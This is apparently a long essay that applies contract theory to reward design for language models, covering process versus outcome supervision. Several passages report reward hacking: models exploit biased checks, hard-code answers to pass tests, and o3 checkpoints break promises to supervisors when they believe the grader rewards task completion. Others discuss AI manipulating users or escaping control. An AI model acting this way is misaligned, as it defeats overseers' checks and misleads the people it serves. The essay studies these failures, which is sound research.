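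All of this depends on the errors averaging out for each response. If a check is biased towards certain outputs, the bias enters the expected update, and more attempts make the model learn it more reliably. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues on arithmetic tasks, in which the word "python" could trigger a false acceptance. The trained model answered 0.6 per cent of problems correctly, compared with 85.6 per cent with an accurate check. When a check rejected answers in English, a model learned to answer in Chinese. A freelance programmer with a test suite has few chances to exploit such biases, whereas a policy can alter almost anything the check reads.

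### Information that leaves the goal alone

Some information can make training faster without favouring any response. Subtracting an amount $b(x)$ that depends only on the prompt, such as a correction for difficulty, leaves the best policy unchanged. It also leaves the expected update unchanged. The contribution of such a baseline is

$$b(x)\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi(y \mid x) \;=\; b(x)\,\nabla\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \;=\; 0,$$

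because the probabilities always sum to one.

Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and a model passes 90 per cent of its attempts at the easy ones and 10 per cent at the hard ones. If the gradient terms are of similar size, the noise in the update depends on the average square of the reward after subtracting any baseline. This average is 0.5 without a baseline, 0.25 with the overall pass rate as the baseline, and 0.09 with each task's own pass rate. As in the freelance contract, knowing the difficulty removes some of the luck from the test result.

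In tasks with many steps, a developer can also reward progress. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to do this without changing which policy is best. She gives every state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, such as the estimated chance of success from there, and adds

$$F(s,s') \;=\; \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards.

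With $\gamma = 1$ and a potential of zero at the end, these extra rewards always sum to $-\Phi$ of the starting state. Suppose a coding model starts with a potential of 0.2, reaches 0.6 by finding the faulty function, falls to 0.3 after a bad edit, and then stops. It receives $+0.4$, $-0.3$ and $-0.3$, which total $-0.2$. A successful attempt that went from 0.2 to 0.6 to 0.9 would also total $-0.2$, so the shaping favours neither attempt overall, although the model gets feedback sooner. A plain bonus of 0.4 for opening the faulty function would instead reward the model for opening it repeatedly. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses that do not come from a potential.

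*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or rescaling can make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the task. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for some learning algorithms, this shaping has the same effect as starting the learner with the potential as its estimate of each state's value. A good potential therefore saves the learner time, as a good first guess does. Without extra knowledge of the task, step grades are guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy only if they enter the reward as differences in a potential.

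### Learning the rule from attempts

Holmström's agent knows the pay rule in advance, so he can respond to payments he never receives. A policy that learns only from its own attempts cannot, which weakens two devices that work well in contracts. The first, as in Mirrlees's example, is to punish only extremely bad and extremely rare results. This has no effect on a policy if those results never occur in training. The second is to check a small share of cases and impose a heavy penalty, which makes learning less efficient because the penalty is noisier. If the developer checks 1 per cent of attempts and multiplies the penalty by 100, the average penalty for bad work is the same as if she checked every attempt, but the average squared penalty is 100 times as large.

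The penalty for moving away from the starting model is a loose counterpart to the agent's private cost of effort. With $\beta = 0.5$, the penalty for making every fix careful is 0.6 reward points if 30 per cent of the starting model's fixes were careful, and 3.5 points if one in a thousand was. The penalty depends on how rare careful fixes were, not on how much work they take. A policy therefore has no incentive to make careless fixes rather than careful ones unless the starting model already makes careless fixes more often or the developer penalises length.

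*Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2024) builds this dependence on the current policy into its definition of an informative reward. The definition measures how well the policy would perform, by the true standard, after one update on the proposed reward. For a simple learner, the criterion multiplies how much better each action really is than what the policy usually does by how much better it looks under the proposed reward, and gives more weight to actions the policy often takes.

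In the simplest case, with one decision between a careful and a careless fix, the criterion is proportional to $p^2(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the share of careful fixes. By this criterion, the same reward is over 600 times as informative for a policy that is careful half the time as for one that is careful once in a hundred attempts. Under Holmström's definition, the signal is informative in both cases. Devidze and colleagues tested their criterion on two small navigation tasks and found that rewards adapted to the learner's current policy sped up learning. Their method requires an expert who already knows a nearly optimal policy, and a developer training a language model on hard problems seldom has such an expert. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) treats informativeness as one of three aims, along with keeping the optimal policy unchanged and making the reward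 easy to interpret.

A policy can learn slowly even from a reward that ranks every pair of responses correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a reward model's accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks correctly, from its reward variance, the spread of its scores among the responses the policy is likely to give. This spread is part of the signal, unlike the noise $\zeta$. If all the likely responses get nearly the same score, the gradient is close to zero, even if the ranking is correct. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the reward variance, so a variance a thousand times smaller raises this lower limit tenfold.

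They tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using a strong reward model in place of human judgment. One of the rewards kept the strong model's ranking exactly but moved its scores closer together. The policy improved more slowly with this reward than with less accurate reward models, which ranked only 59 to 66 per cent of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the prompts), one of these inaccurate models even worked better than the strong model's own scores. Across the six reward models (the one with compressed scores and five less accurate ones), the gain in true quality after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers, and 0.94 with a measure that averaged variance and accuracy. Accuracy still mattered in longer runs, where quality under the inaccurate rewards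 levelled off sooner and could fall.

Razin and colleagues put all the rewards on a common scale, so the difference did not come from their units. A developer could still enlarge small differences within a group of attempts, as GRPO does when it divides by the group's standard deviation. This helps if the differences are real, but it enlarges noise just as much. Razin and colleagues' theory also implies that no reward model is best for every policy, and in experiments with several Pythia and Llama models, the best reward model varied with the starting model.

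### When random rewards raise scores

A reward assigned by coin toss has a likelihood ratio of 1 for every behaviour, so a model should learn nothing from it. Yet Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points from rewards for correct answers. Llama and OLMo models often gained nothing from random rewards.

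Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20 per cent, a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one of 0.05 can rise only to 0.06. They argue that this asymmetry strengthens habits the model already has, even when the reward does not favour them. Before training, the Qwen model reasoned by writing code that it did not run in 65 per cent of its answers, and under spurious rewards that share rose to over 90 per cent.

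*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers a different explanation: the model had seen the test problems before, and training helped it retrieve the answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6 per cent of MATH-500 problems from the first 60 per cent of their text, compared with 3.8 per cent for a Llama model. On newly generated ten-step calculations, random rewards brought no meaningful gain. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found signs of memorization in Qwen3-8B too, but not in Llama or OLMo. On another benchmark, it found a small gain on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which suggests that the model had only learned to format its answers better.

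Neither explanation accounts for all the results. Chen and colleagues calculate that clipping is too weak to give a useful learning signal, and they report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models as well. They suggest that random rewards do less damage to a strong model because it gives fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested that idea by training two checkpoints of OLMo-2 on identical responses with identical random rewards. With one set of responses, the later checkpoint gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one 0.6. With the other set, the gains were 13.7 and 2.9. The number of wrong answers rewarded by chance was the same for both checkpoints, so something else about the later one must explain its larger gains. The problems were synthetic, which makes memorization an unlikely cause.

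The effect also depended on the prompt. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent on real problems. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23 per cent. They conclude that random updates can bring out abilities that the model already has and that the prompt elicits. The best runs gained far more than average, though. One of the later checkpoint's 16 runs rose from 13.5 to 80 per cent, while the average gain in that group was 4.5 points, so a developer who tried random rewards once would probably have gained little.

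These results mean that a rising score is poor evidence that a new signal is informative. To check, a developer can train the same model with a random reward. Gupta and Joshi recommend this, along with testing more than one family of models and using problems published after the model's training data. The results are consistent with the calculation that a random reward has no expected effect on a single unclipped update. Clipping changes the update, and over many steps even random changes to the parameters can alter the average score, because the score does not respond equally to changes in opposite directions.

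### Reward as selection

Another objection is that reward isn't pay. A programmer wants money, whereas a reward is a number that an algorithm uses to adjust a model's parameters. The model may behave in ways that get high rewards without having any notion of reward, just as a racehorse bred for speed need not know about prizes.

Holmström's proof uses the agent's preferences only to predict that he will take the action that is best for him under a given rule. A developer needs to predict that training on a given reward will produce a policy that scores well on it. If it does, the arguments about gaps and noise hold whatever the model wants. But training may fail to find such a policy, and the prediction covers only situations like those in training. In new situations, a model that cares about the task and a model that tries to please its grader may behave differently, even if the same rewards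 produced both.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured how reward-seeking a model is, meaning how far it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which graders reward one coding style and users prefer another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. They judged the model more reward-seeking the more each copy's code followed the style that graders reward in its documents. They instilled these beliefs through training because a model may recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test.

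They applied the method to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during the run, while its preferences between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on some evaluations but uncertain on others.

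The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports a test of honesty in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then needs that tool to finish its task. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9 per cent when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise close to 87 per cent of the time, so most of the effect came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty.

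To test the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party each time on short programming tasks, but on three other evaluations it wrongly showed the model trained to please the user leaning slightly towards the grader. They also tested a model that the research organisation Redwood Research had trained to cheat on its rewards. On one coding style, its tendency to follow the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

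A reward-seeking model is closer to Holmström's agent than a policy that has only learned rewarded habits, because it acts on its beliefs about the reward rule. The developer then has to consider those beliefs as well as the reward itself. If the late o3 checkpoint wrongly concluded that nobody was grading honesty, it might break a promise that an accurate honesty reward had taught it to keep.

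## What step-by-step grading adds to a check of the outcome

An outcome check is a sufficient statistic for a model's conduct if, given the result, no other signal depends on how the model worked. It isn't sufficient when a model can reach a right answer through flawed reasoning and a grader can see the flaw. Whether this matters depends on what the developer wants. A student using a model as a tutor needs correct steps, while someone who only wants the value of an integral may not care how the model found it.

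A developer who cares only about final answers may still gain from grading steps, because the grades show which part of a long attempt earned or lost the reward, and this can make learning faster. Process supervision can also reveal conduct that can't be seen from the outcome.

### Right answers from flawed reasoning

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on grade-school word problems. Some versions learned only from whether their final answers were right, while others imitated worked solutions written by people. For most versions, raters then checked every step in 200 solutions with the right final answer.

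In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model had to work out how many masks he uses in two days. It correctly found that he uses six a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two anyway, and gave the right answer, 12.

The table shows the error rates when the model made 96 attempts at each problem and picked one, either by majority vote or with the help of a grader (a second model that scores solutions).

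| Training | How the model picked its answer | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a flawed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Grader trained on outcomes | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Scores from a grader trained on outcomes | Grader trained on outcomes | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitating worked solutions | Grader trained on outcomes | 14.8% | 4.4% |
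| Imitating worked solutions | Grader trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

With majority voting, the two kinds of training led to almost the same share of wrong answers, but the model trained on final answers made many more mistakes in solutions that reached the right answer. An outcome check gives those solutions full marks. The figures for flawed steps are noisy because raters often disagreed. The 12.4 per cent in the third row would be 2.1 per cent if a flaw counted only when both raters saw it, and 22.8 per cent if one rater was enough.

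Uesato and colleagues expect outcomes to be a worse guide to conduct in fields other than mathematics. A wrong step in a calculation usually makes the answer wrong, but an assistant may get higher satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users.

### What a step grader has to measure

A grader that only predicts the final result is like the log line in the freelance contract. Suppose sound reasoning reaches the right answer 90 per cent of the time and flawed reasoning 30 per cent. One grader judges the steps and approves 80 per cent of sound solutions and 20 per cent of flawed ones, whether or not the answer is right. Another predicts whether the answer is right, and approves 90 per cent of solutions with right answers and 10 per cent of those with wrong ones. The table gives the likelihood ratio of sound to flawed reasoning.

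| Evidence | Grader that judges the steps | Grader that predicts the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, approved | 12 | 3 |
| Right answer, rejected | 0.75 | 3 |
| Wrong answer, approved | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Wrong answer, rejected | 0.04 | 0.14 |

Once the developer knows the answer, the grader that predicts the answer adds no information about whether a solution is sound, because its verdict never changes the likelihood ratio between sound and flawed solutions. Its verdict is informative only when used on its own, where it approves 82 per cent of sound solutions and 34 per cent of flawed ones.

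The labels used to train a grader don't determine whether it judges steps or outcomes. Uesato and colleagues trained one grader only to predict whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions agreed with people's labels for the steps 85 per cent of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77 per cent of the time. They suspect that the grader could recognise a correct step more easily than it could work out the answer. This would explain why training on its scores led to so many fewer flawed steps than training directly on final answers.

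The same thing often happens with newer models, but not always. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* found correlations of 0.78 to 1.00 between graders' accuracy on outcomes and on steps during training on outcomes alone. One grader, based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, quickly got better at judging final results but later got worse at finding wrong steps. The paper's explanation is that a weaker model may learn to predict whether a solution fails without properly checking how. A developer can test for this by comparing the grader's scores for sound and flawed solutions that reached the same answer.

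In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured what a grader adds to a known result. They had coding agents write tests for 158 known bugs and collected 1,255 attempts. A developer could see whether a test ran and failed on the faulty code, as it should. The researchers also ran each test on the repaired code and after an unrelated change, to check whether it detected the bug itself. Only 29 per cent of the tests that ran and failed on the faulty code met this stricter standard.

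Judge models then scored the transcripts without seeing any of these results. Yan and colleagues predicted the stricter result from the visible result and the cost of the attempt, then measured how much the judges' scores improved the prediction. Without a judge, the prediction had a 0.826 chance of ranking a good test above a bad one. Four judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters raised that chance by at most 0.023, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A judge with 32 billion parameters raised it by 0.050. Simple counts, such as how many files the agent read and how often it ran its test, could replace more than half of that gain.

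The large judge helped most where the visible result was least informative. It added 0.110 for the weakest agent's attempts but only 0.012 for the strongest agent's. Among tests that ran and failed, 42 per cent of those the judge scored above the median detected the bug, compared with 17 per cent of the rest.

When the judge was told the visible result, the chance that its score alone gave a correct ranking rose from 0.728 to 0.831. But the amount the score added to the prediction rose only from 0.050 to 0.056, so most of the apparent improvement repeated what the developer already knew. This is a reason to hide the result from step graders, just as the experiments on outcome bias suggest hiding it from human reviewers. The study is about evaluation, so it doesn't show that training on the judge's score would help.

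### Which step lost the reward

If the developer wants only right answers and has an accurate check for them, step grades can help only by making learning faster. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) explains that learning from outcomes can be slow because a learner who sees only outcomes can judge a step only by how it changes the distribution of results. If a good step raises the chance of success from 40 to 50 per cent, the learner needs about 200 attempts with the step and 200 without it before the difference reaches two standard errors. A reliable label for the step gives the same information at once.

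*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on step labels. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to competition mathematics problems, stopping at the first mistake in each solution. For a correct solution, these labels contain the same information as an outcome label, but for a wrong one they also give the location of the first mistake. The location matters most on hard problems. If 95 per cent of attempts fail, learning that an attempt failed provides only 0.07 bits of information, and learning which of ten equally likely steps contains the first mistake provides another 3.3 bits.

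Lightman and colleagues used the labels to train a grader based on GPT-4, which then chose the best of many solutions to each problem. With this grader, the system solved 78.2 per cent of 500 test problems. On newer science and mathematics exams, it solved 72.9 per cent, compared with 63.8 per cent for a grader trained on outcomes and 61.3 per cent for majority voting. They didn't use either grader to train the model that wrote the solutions.

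The two graders had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. They trained three sets of graders on identical solutions, using the large grader in place of human labellers. The first set was trained on whether the final answer was right, the second on whether the large grader accepted the whole solution, and the third on the large grader's verdict on each step. The second set did better than the first because it did not learn to approve right answers with flawed reasoning. The third did better still because it learned where solutions went wrong.

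Uesato and colleagues found little difference in final-answer accuracy between grading each step and grading only the outcome. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of data, since Uesato and colleagues had step labels for only 1,560 solutions.

### Recovering step rewards from totals

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, asked whether learning from outcomes is inherently harder than learning from steps. In their model, an attempt has $H$ steps, each step has a true reward, and the outcome is the sum of those rewards. A developer who sees only the totals can fit a step-reward function $\hat r$ whose sums match them as closely as possible, then use it to fill in the missing step grades.

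Let $J(\pi)$ be the true average total for a policy $\pi$, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ the average total according to the fitted rewards. Jia and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy satisfies

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of attempts, $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, and $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant. The coefficient $C$ measures how well the data cover the new policy. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some action in some state and how often the policy that collected the data did.

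The theorem assumes that one fixed policy collected the attempts independently and in advance, and that the true reward function is among the candidates. The bound is useful only if $C$ is small. If $C$ stays the same, doubling the number of steps multiplies the data needed for a given accuracy by eight. Because this increase is polynomial rather than exponential, Jia and colleagues conclude that any practical advantage of process supervision probably comes from weaknesses in the training algorithms.

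*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) narrows the gap further. It proves upper and lower bounds showing that learning from outcomes instead of step labels is statistically harder by a factor of $H$, the number of steps. Labeling every step can easily cost $H$ times as much as labeling the outcome. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the example of a compliance assistant that reasons in 12 legal steps, where process supervision requires 12 labels and outcome supervision requires only the final verdict.

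The proof by Jia and colleagues depends on different paths passing through the same states. Fitted rewards might be too high for one step and too low for another, so that the errors cancel in the total. If many paths pass through the state between them, they combine the steps in different ways, and the errors show up in some of the totals. But a language model's state is usually the whole text so far, and only one path leads to it. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of states and actions then amounts to coverage of whole attempts, which can be exponentially worse. With 20 choices between two equally likely options, for example, the coverage ratio for single actions can be as low as 2, while the ratio for a whole attempt is about a million.

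The theorem also doesn't cover conduct that the outcome hides. It treats the outcome as the sum of the true step rewards, so a flaw that matters always lowers the total. In the face-mask problem, the outcome got full marks despite the flawed step, so no amount of outcome data would have revealed the flaw.

### Rewarding progress

A developer can also generate step grades automatically by stopping an attempt partway, having a model finish it many times, and counting how often the model succeeds. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) report that early graders of this kind improved on outcome rewards by only 1 to 2 per cent. They argue that a step's reward should be the change it makes in the chance of success, not the chance itself.

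For example, a coding model might work around a bug or rewrite the faulty function. After the workaround, 80 per cent of attempts succeed whatever the coding model does next. After the rewrite, the model used for grading succeeds half the time, although the right next edit always works. If the reward for each of the two steps is the chance of success after it, the workaround earns $0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6$ and the rewrite followed by the right edit earns only $0.5 + 1 = 1.5$. If the reward is instead the change in that chance, which was 0.4 at the start, the workaround earns $0.4 + 0 = 0.4$ and the rewrite followed by the right edit earns $0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6$. Jia and colleagues prove more generally that maximising the total change, measured under any policy, leads to the policy that is best for the original reward, while maximising the total of the chances themselves can lead to a worse one.

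Setlur and colleagues measure progress with a separate model, called the prover. If the prover were the model in training, the grades would add nothing, because the usual update already credits each step with how much it changes that model's chance of success. A prover that almost always or almost never succeeds is also no use, because its chance of success hardly changes from step to step.

Suppose the model in training succeeds 30 per cent of the time after a good step and 10 per cent after a bad one. The developer can build stronger provers by giving the same model several tries and counting a success if any try succeeds.

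| Tries | Chance after the good step | Chance after the bad step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

In Setlur and colleagues' experiments on choosing steps while solving a problem, a prover given four tries worked better than one given two or 32. They then used progress as a reward in reinforcement learning on competition mathematics, with Google's Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters. Rewarding progress raised accuracy by more than 6 percentage points over outcome rewards alone, and reached the same accuracy with a fifth to a sixth of the training. The smaller model was the best prover for both, even though the models in training soon overtook it.

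These grades help to assign credit but contain no new information about which attempt was better. As with potential-based shaping, they add up over an attempt to the final result minus an amount that is the same for every attempt at the problem. The update differs from outcome training only in crediting each step with its own progress. Setlur and colleagues deliberately don't grade steps for correctness, since a model may need trivial or even wrong steps to find an answer. A developer who cares about the reasoning itself needs a different grader.

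### Sums, minimums and a few outcome checks

Graders that judge correctness have been harder to use in reinforcement learning. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) note that DeepSeek listed such graders among its unsuccessful attempts, and blame the usual practice of adding up the rewards for later steps. They trained a grader on Lightman and colleagues' labels and used it to train three Qwen models. When they summed the rewards, training collapsed almost immediately. The models learned to write steps that planned a solution, which the grader scored highly, but never solved the problem.

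Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum, so the worst step determines the value of the whole attempt:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\,[\min(r_1,\dots,r_n)].$$

Ten planning steps scored 0.9 each give a total reward of 9 if the scores are summed, but 0.9 if the reward is the minimum score. If a wrong step scored −0.8 follows, the sum is still 8.2, but the minimum is −0.8. Using the minimum assigns blame to the worst step and those before it, and neither credit nor blame to later steps. With the minimum in place of the sum, training with the step grader alone matched training on final answers while using about 30 per cent as many training steps.

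The minimum step score suits mathematics, where one wrong line can invalidate a proof, but it doesn't penalize omissions. Cheng and colleagues saw models give answers with a single step or none, and changed the baseline to prevent the single-step answers. An outcome check catches such omissions directly. Adding just 10 per cent of rewards based on final answers produced their best model, which solved 82.5 per cent of one set of competition problems and averaged 53.3 per cent over five sets.

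*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) reported that a data-analysis agent trained with step grades reached 78.7 per cent on one benchmark and 64.8 per cent on another, more than the same kind of model trained on outcomes alone. The outcome-trained model's responses became much less varied, and its reward stopped rising after 200 training steps. Step grades raised the chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, but training on outcomes alone did not. Setlur and colleagues saw a similar loss of variety. When they allowed 64 or more tries per problem, their outcome-trained model solved fewer problems than an earlier version that had only learned to imitate example solutions.

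These experiments support adding step grades to an outcome check more than replacing the check with them. *VeriGate* also combines the two. It uses the outcome check to determine when step grades count, because learned step graders can be biased, poorly calibrated and open to exploitation.

### The safety case for supervising process

The safety argument for step-by-step grading is for using it instead of outcome rewards, not alongside them. Stuhlmüller and Byun made this argument in 2022 in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, written for Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant. They want people to break a task into steps they understand and supervise each step directly. A business adviser trained this way would learn to make decisions that look good to a well-informed supervisor beforehand, whereas one trained on outcomes would learn to make whatever decisions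 raise returns.

Step-by-step grading works where outcomes are unavailable, as in policy decisions or forecasts of the next few decades. Step grades are then the only signals the developer has. Grading only the steps also leaves the system no outcome measure to game. Stuhlmüller and Byun argue that a capable enough system trained on such a measure will eventually raise it by compromising sensors or corrupting institutions, if that is easier than doing the task.

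Uesato and colleagues describe a milder case, in which an assistant talks to the same person repeatedly. If its reward is the person's total satisfaction, it gains by steering them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people grade each action separately, a later change in the person's preferences doesn't affect the reward for the action that caused it, so training doesn't encourage such steering.

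This protection works only if the grade for a step doesn't depend on what happens afterwards. Progress rewards don't meet this condition, because they are derived from outcomes. If hard-coding the expected answers passes the visible tests, a step towards hard-coding counts as progress. Much of the evidence that step rewards improve performance is therefore about a different kind of reward from the one the safety argument recommends.

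Holden Karnofsky's version, described in Byrnes's *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (2023), makes the separation explicit. The AI thinks for a limited time without access to the internet or people, then proposes an action. Auditors examine a small share of the proposals before anyone carries them out. Each verdict changes only the thinking that led to that proposal. If the AI successfully manipulates someone, that success never feeds back into training. The method is now also called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

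Byrnes agrees that step-by-step grading would stop training from accidentally reinforcing small, unnoticed acts of manipulation or power-seeking. He doubts it would do much about an AI that has acquired harmful long-term aims in some other way. An AI that predicts its auditors well must form expectations about the future, and he thinks it will probably develop preferences about the future as well. Karnofsky thinks an AI is noticeably less likely to develop harmful long-term aims if training never reinforces unintended outcomes.

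### Fallible graders and lost performance

Auditors make mistakes, so training on their verdicts teaches the AI to propose steps that look better than they are. Karnofsky replies, and Byrnes agrees, that this habit is much less dangerous than a habit of seizing resources or escaping control. But it still limits how much can be learned from step grades. Byrnes also points out that each written step is itself the outcome of thinking that nobody has inspected. Uesato and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning need not match its internal reasoning. Ought's proposal addresses this by limiting uninterpretable computation, while Karnofsky's allows hours of it between steps.

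Byrnes's main objection is that grading each step would make an AI perform worse. Suppose an AI designing an aircraft proposes asking a bolt supplier at what temperature it tempers its steel. This may be an excellent idea, but an auditor who hasn't followed the project can't distinguish it from a thousand similar proposals that lead nowhere. To grade it well, she might have to redo much of the work. She also can't tell whether an AI that asks to buy a safety standard is really unsure what the standard contains. And she will reject good steps whose reasons she can't follow. Byrnes suspects that an AI trained this way could not do anything significant. But he assumes an AI that learns rather like a human brain, and he warns that his conclusions may not apply to language models.

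Lightman and colleagues found that process supervision produced better graders in mathematics, and they also considered it safer. Byrnes allows that process supervision may not reduce the performance of current systems and may even improve it. But mathematics is an unusually easy case, since a grader can check most lines against earlier ones without knowing the history of a project. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that training a whole system on results can almost always do better on any single metric.

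Adding an outcome check to the reward, as the most successful experiments do, can recover some of that performance. But it also brings back the incentive that grading only the steps is meant to remove for safety, because training again reinforces whatever produced the result.

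## Informative signals that reward the wrong work

Holmström's condition compares the action the principal wants with slightly less of the same effort, but agents often have other kinds of alternatives. Instead of making a careful fix, a programmer may write code just to pass the tests, or neglect work that nobody measures. Rewarding an informative signal may fail to deter such conduct, and may even encourage it.

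### A check that catches only carelessness

Suppose the freelance programmer can now write code that merely satisfies the visible tests. This takes as little effort as a careless fix and passes the tests as often as a careful one. The client considers adding an automatic format check. It passes 95 per cent of careful fixes, 60 per cent of careless fixes and 95 per cent of code written just to pass the tests. For a given kind of work, the result of the format check is independent of the test result.

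| Evidence | Likelihood ratio, careful to careless | Likelihood ratio, careful to test-written |
|---|---|---|
| Tests pass, format passes | 3.2 | 1 |
| Tests pass, format fails | 0.25 | 1 |
| Tests fail, format passes | 0.53 | 1 |
| Tests fail, format fails | 0.04 | 1 |

No payment rule based only on the tests and the format check can get careful work, because code written to pass the tests earns the same average pay as a careful fix and takes less effort. If carelessness were the only temptation, the format check would be more useful than the reviewer. It would lower the client's average payment from 4.25 to 4.04, while the reviewer would lower it only to 4.18.

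A reviewer can solve this problem if she recognises code written merely to pass the tests. If she approves only 20 per cent of such code, the client can use the tests and her verdict to secure careful work for an average payment of 4.29. The format check, which is worthless until another signal deters such code, then lowers the average payment to 4.22.

In training, the format check does some good even without the reviewer. Suppose a model's fixes are at first 30 per cent careful, 50 per cent careless and 20 per cent test-written, with the same pass rates. Under the exponential formula with $\beta = 0.5$, a reward of 1 for passing the tests changes these shares to 38, 37 and 25 per cent. Adding a reward of 1 for passing the format check changes them to 43, 28 and 29 per cent. The developer gets more careful fixes but also more test-written ones, and the ratio of careful to test-written fixes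 stays at three to two.

### Local and global informativeness

In *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach*, Chaigneau and colleagues call a signal locally informative if it changes the likelihood ratio between the wanted action and neighbouring levels of effort. They call it globally informative if it does so for every alternative. Let $p^{e}_{q,s}$ be the probability of output $q$ and signal $s$ under action $e$, and let $e^*$ be the wanted action. For every $e \neq e^*$ there must be an output $q$ and two signal values $s$ and $s'$ such that

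$$\frac{p^{e}_{q,s}}{p^{e^*}_{q,s}} \;\neq\; \frac{p^{e}_{q,s'}}{p^{e^*}_{q,s'}}.$$

In their example, an employee can invest in a project within the firm's expertise, shirk, or spend the firm's money on a far-fetched project that interests him. His hours in the office are evidence about whether he shirks. But he also comes to the office if he pursues the far-fetched project, so attendance records have no value if he is tempted by that project rather than by shirking. An audit of which project he chose would provide evidence about both shirking and the far-fetched project.

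The example also shows that "local" may have no clear meaning, because the three actions have no order. The same is true of a coding model, since hard-coding the expected answers is a different kind of action from careful repair, not a slightly weaker form of it.

*The Generalized Informativeness Principle* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2014), an earlier version of the paper, credits Holmström and Milgrom with noticing in 1987 that a signal has no value if it gives information only about alternatives that don't constrain the contract. A globally informative signal always has value if exactly one alternative constrains the contract, but it can be worthless if several do.

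In the paper's counterexample, careful work takes one unit of effort, and two kinds of shirking, which can be thought of as neglecting design and neglecting testing, take none. Output is good or bad, the signal is high or low, and careful work makes all four combinations equally likely. Neglecting design halves the chance of good output with a high signal, while neglecting testing halves the chance of good output with a low signal. Paying more for a high signal therefore makes neglecting design less attractive and neglecting testing more attractive by the same amount, so the best contract ignores the signal.

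Chaigneau and colleagues prove that such exceptions have measure zero, so almost any small change in the probabilities or costs upsets this balance and gives the signal some value. They also prove that no weaker condition is enough when the agent's preferences are unknown. If a signal misses even one alternative, it has no value for a whole range of effort costs.

A developer rarely knows in advance which shortcut will be easiest for a model. But she can list the shortcuts she knows about and check, for each one, whether some signal in the reward would change the likelihood ratio. Different signals can cover different shortcuts, as the reviewer and the format check show.

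### Work that nobody measures

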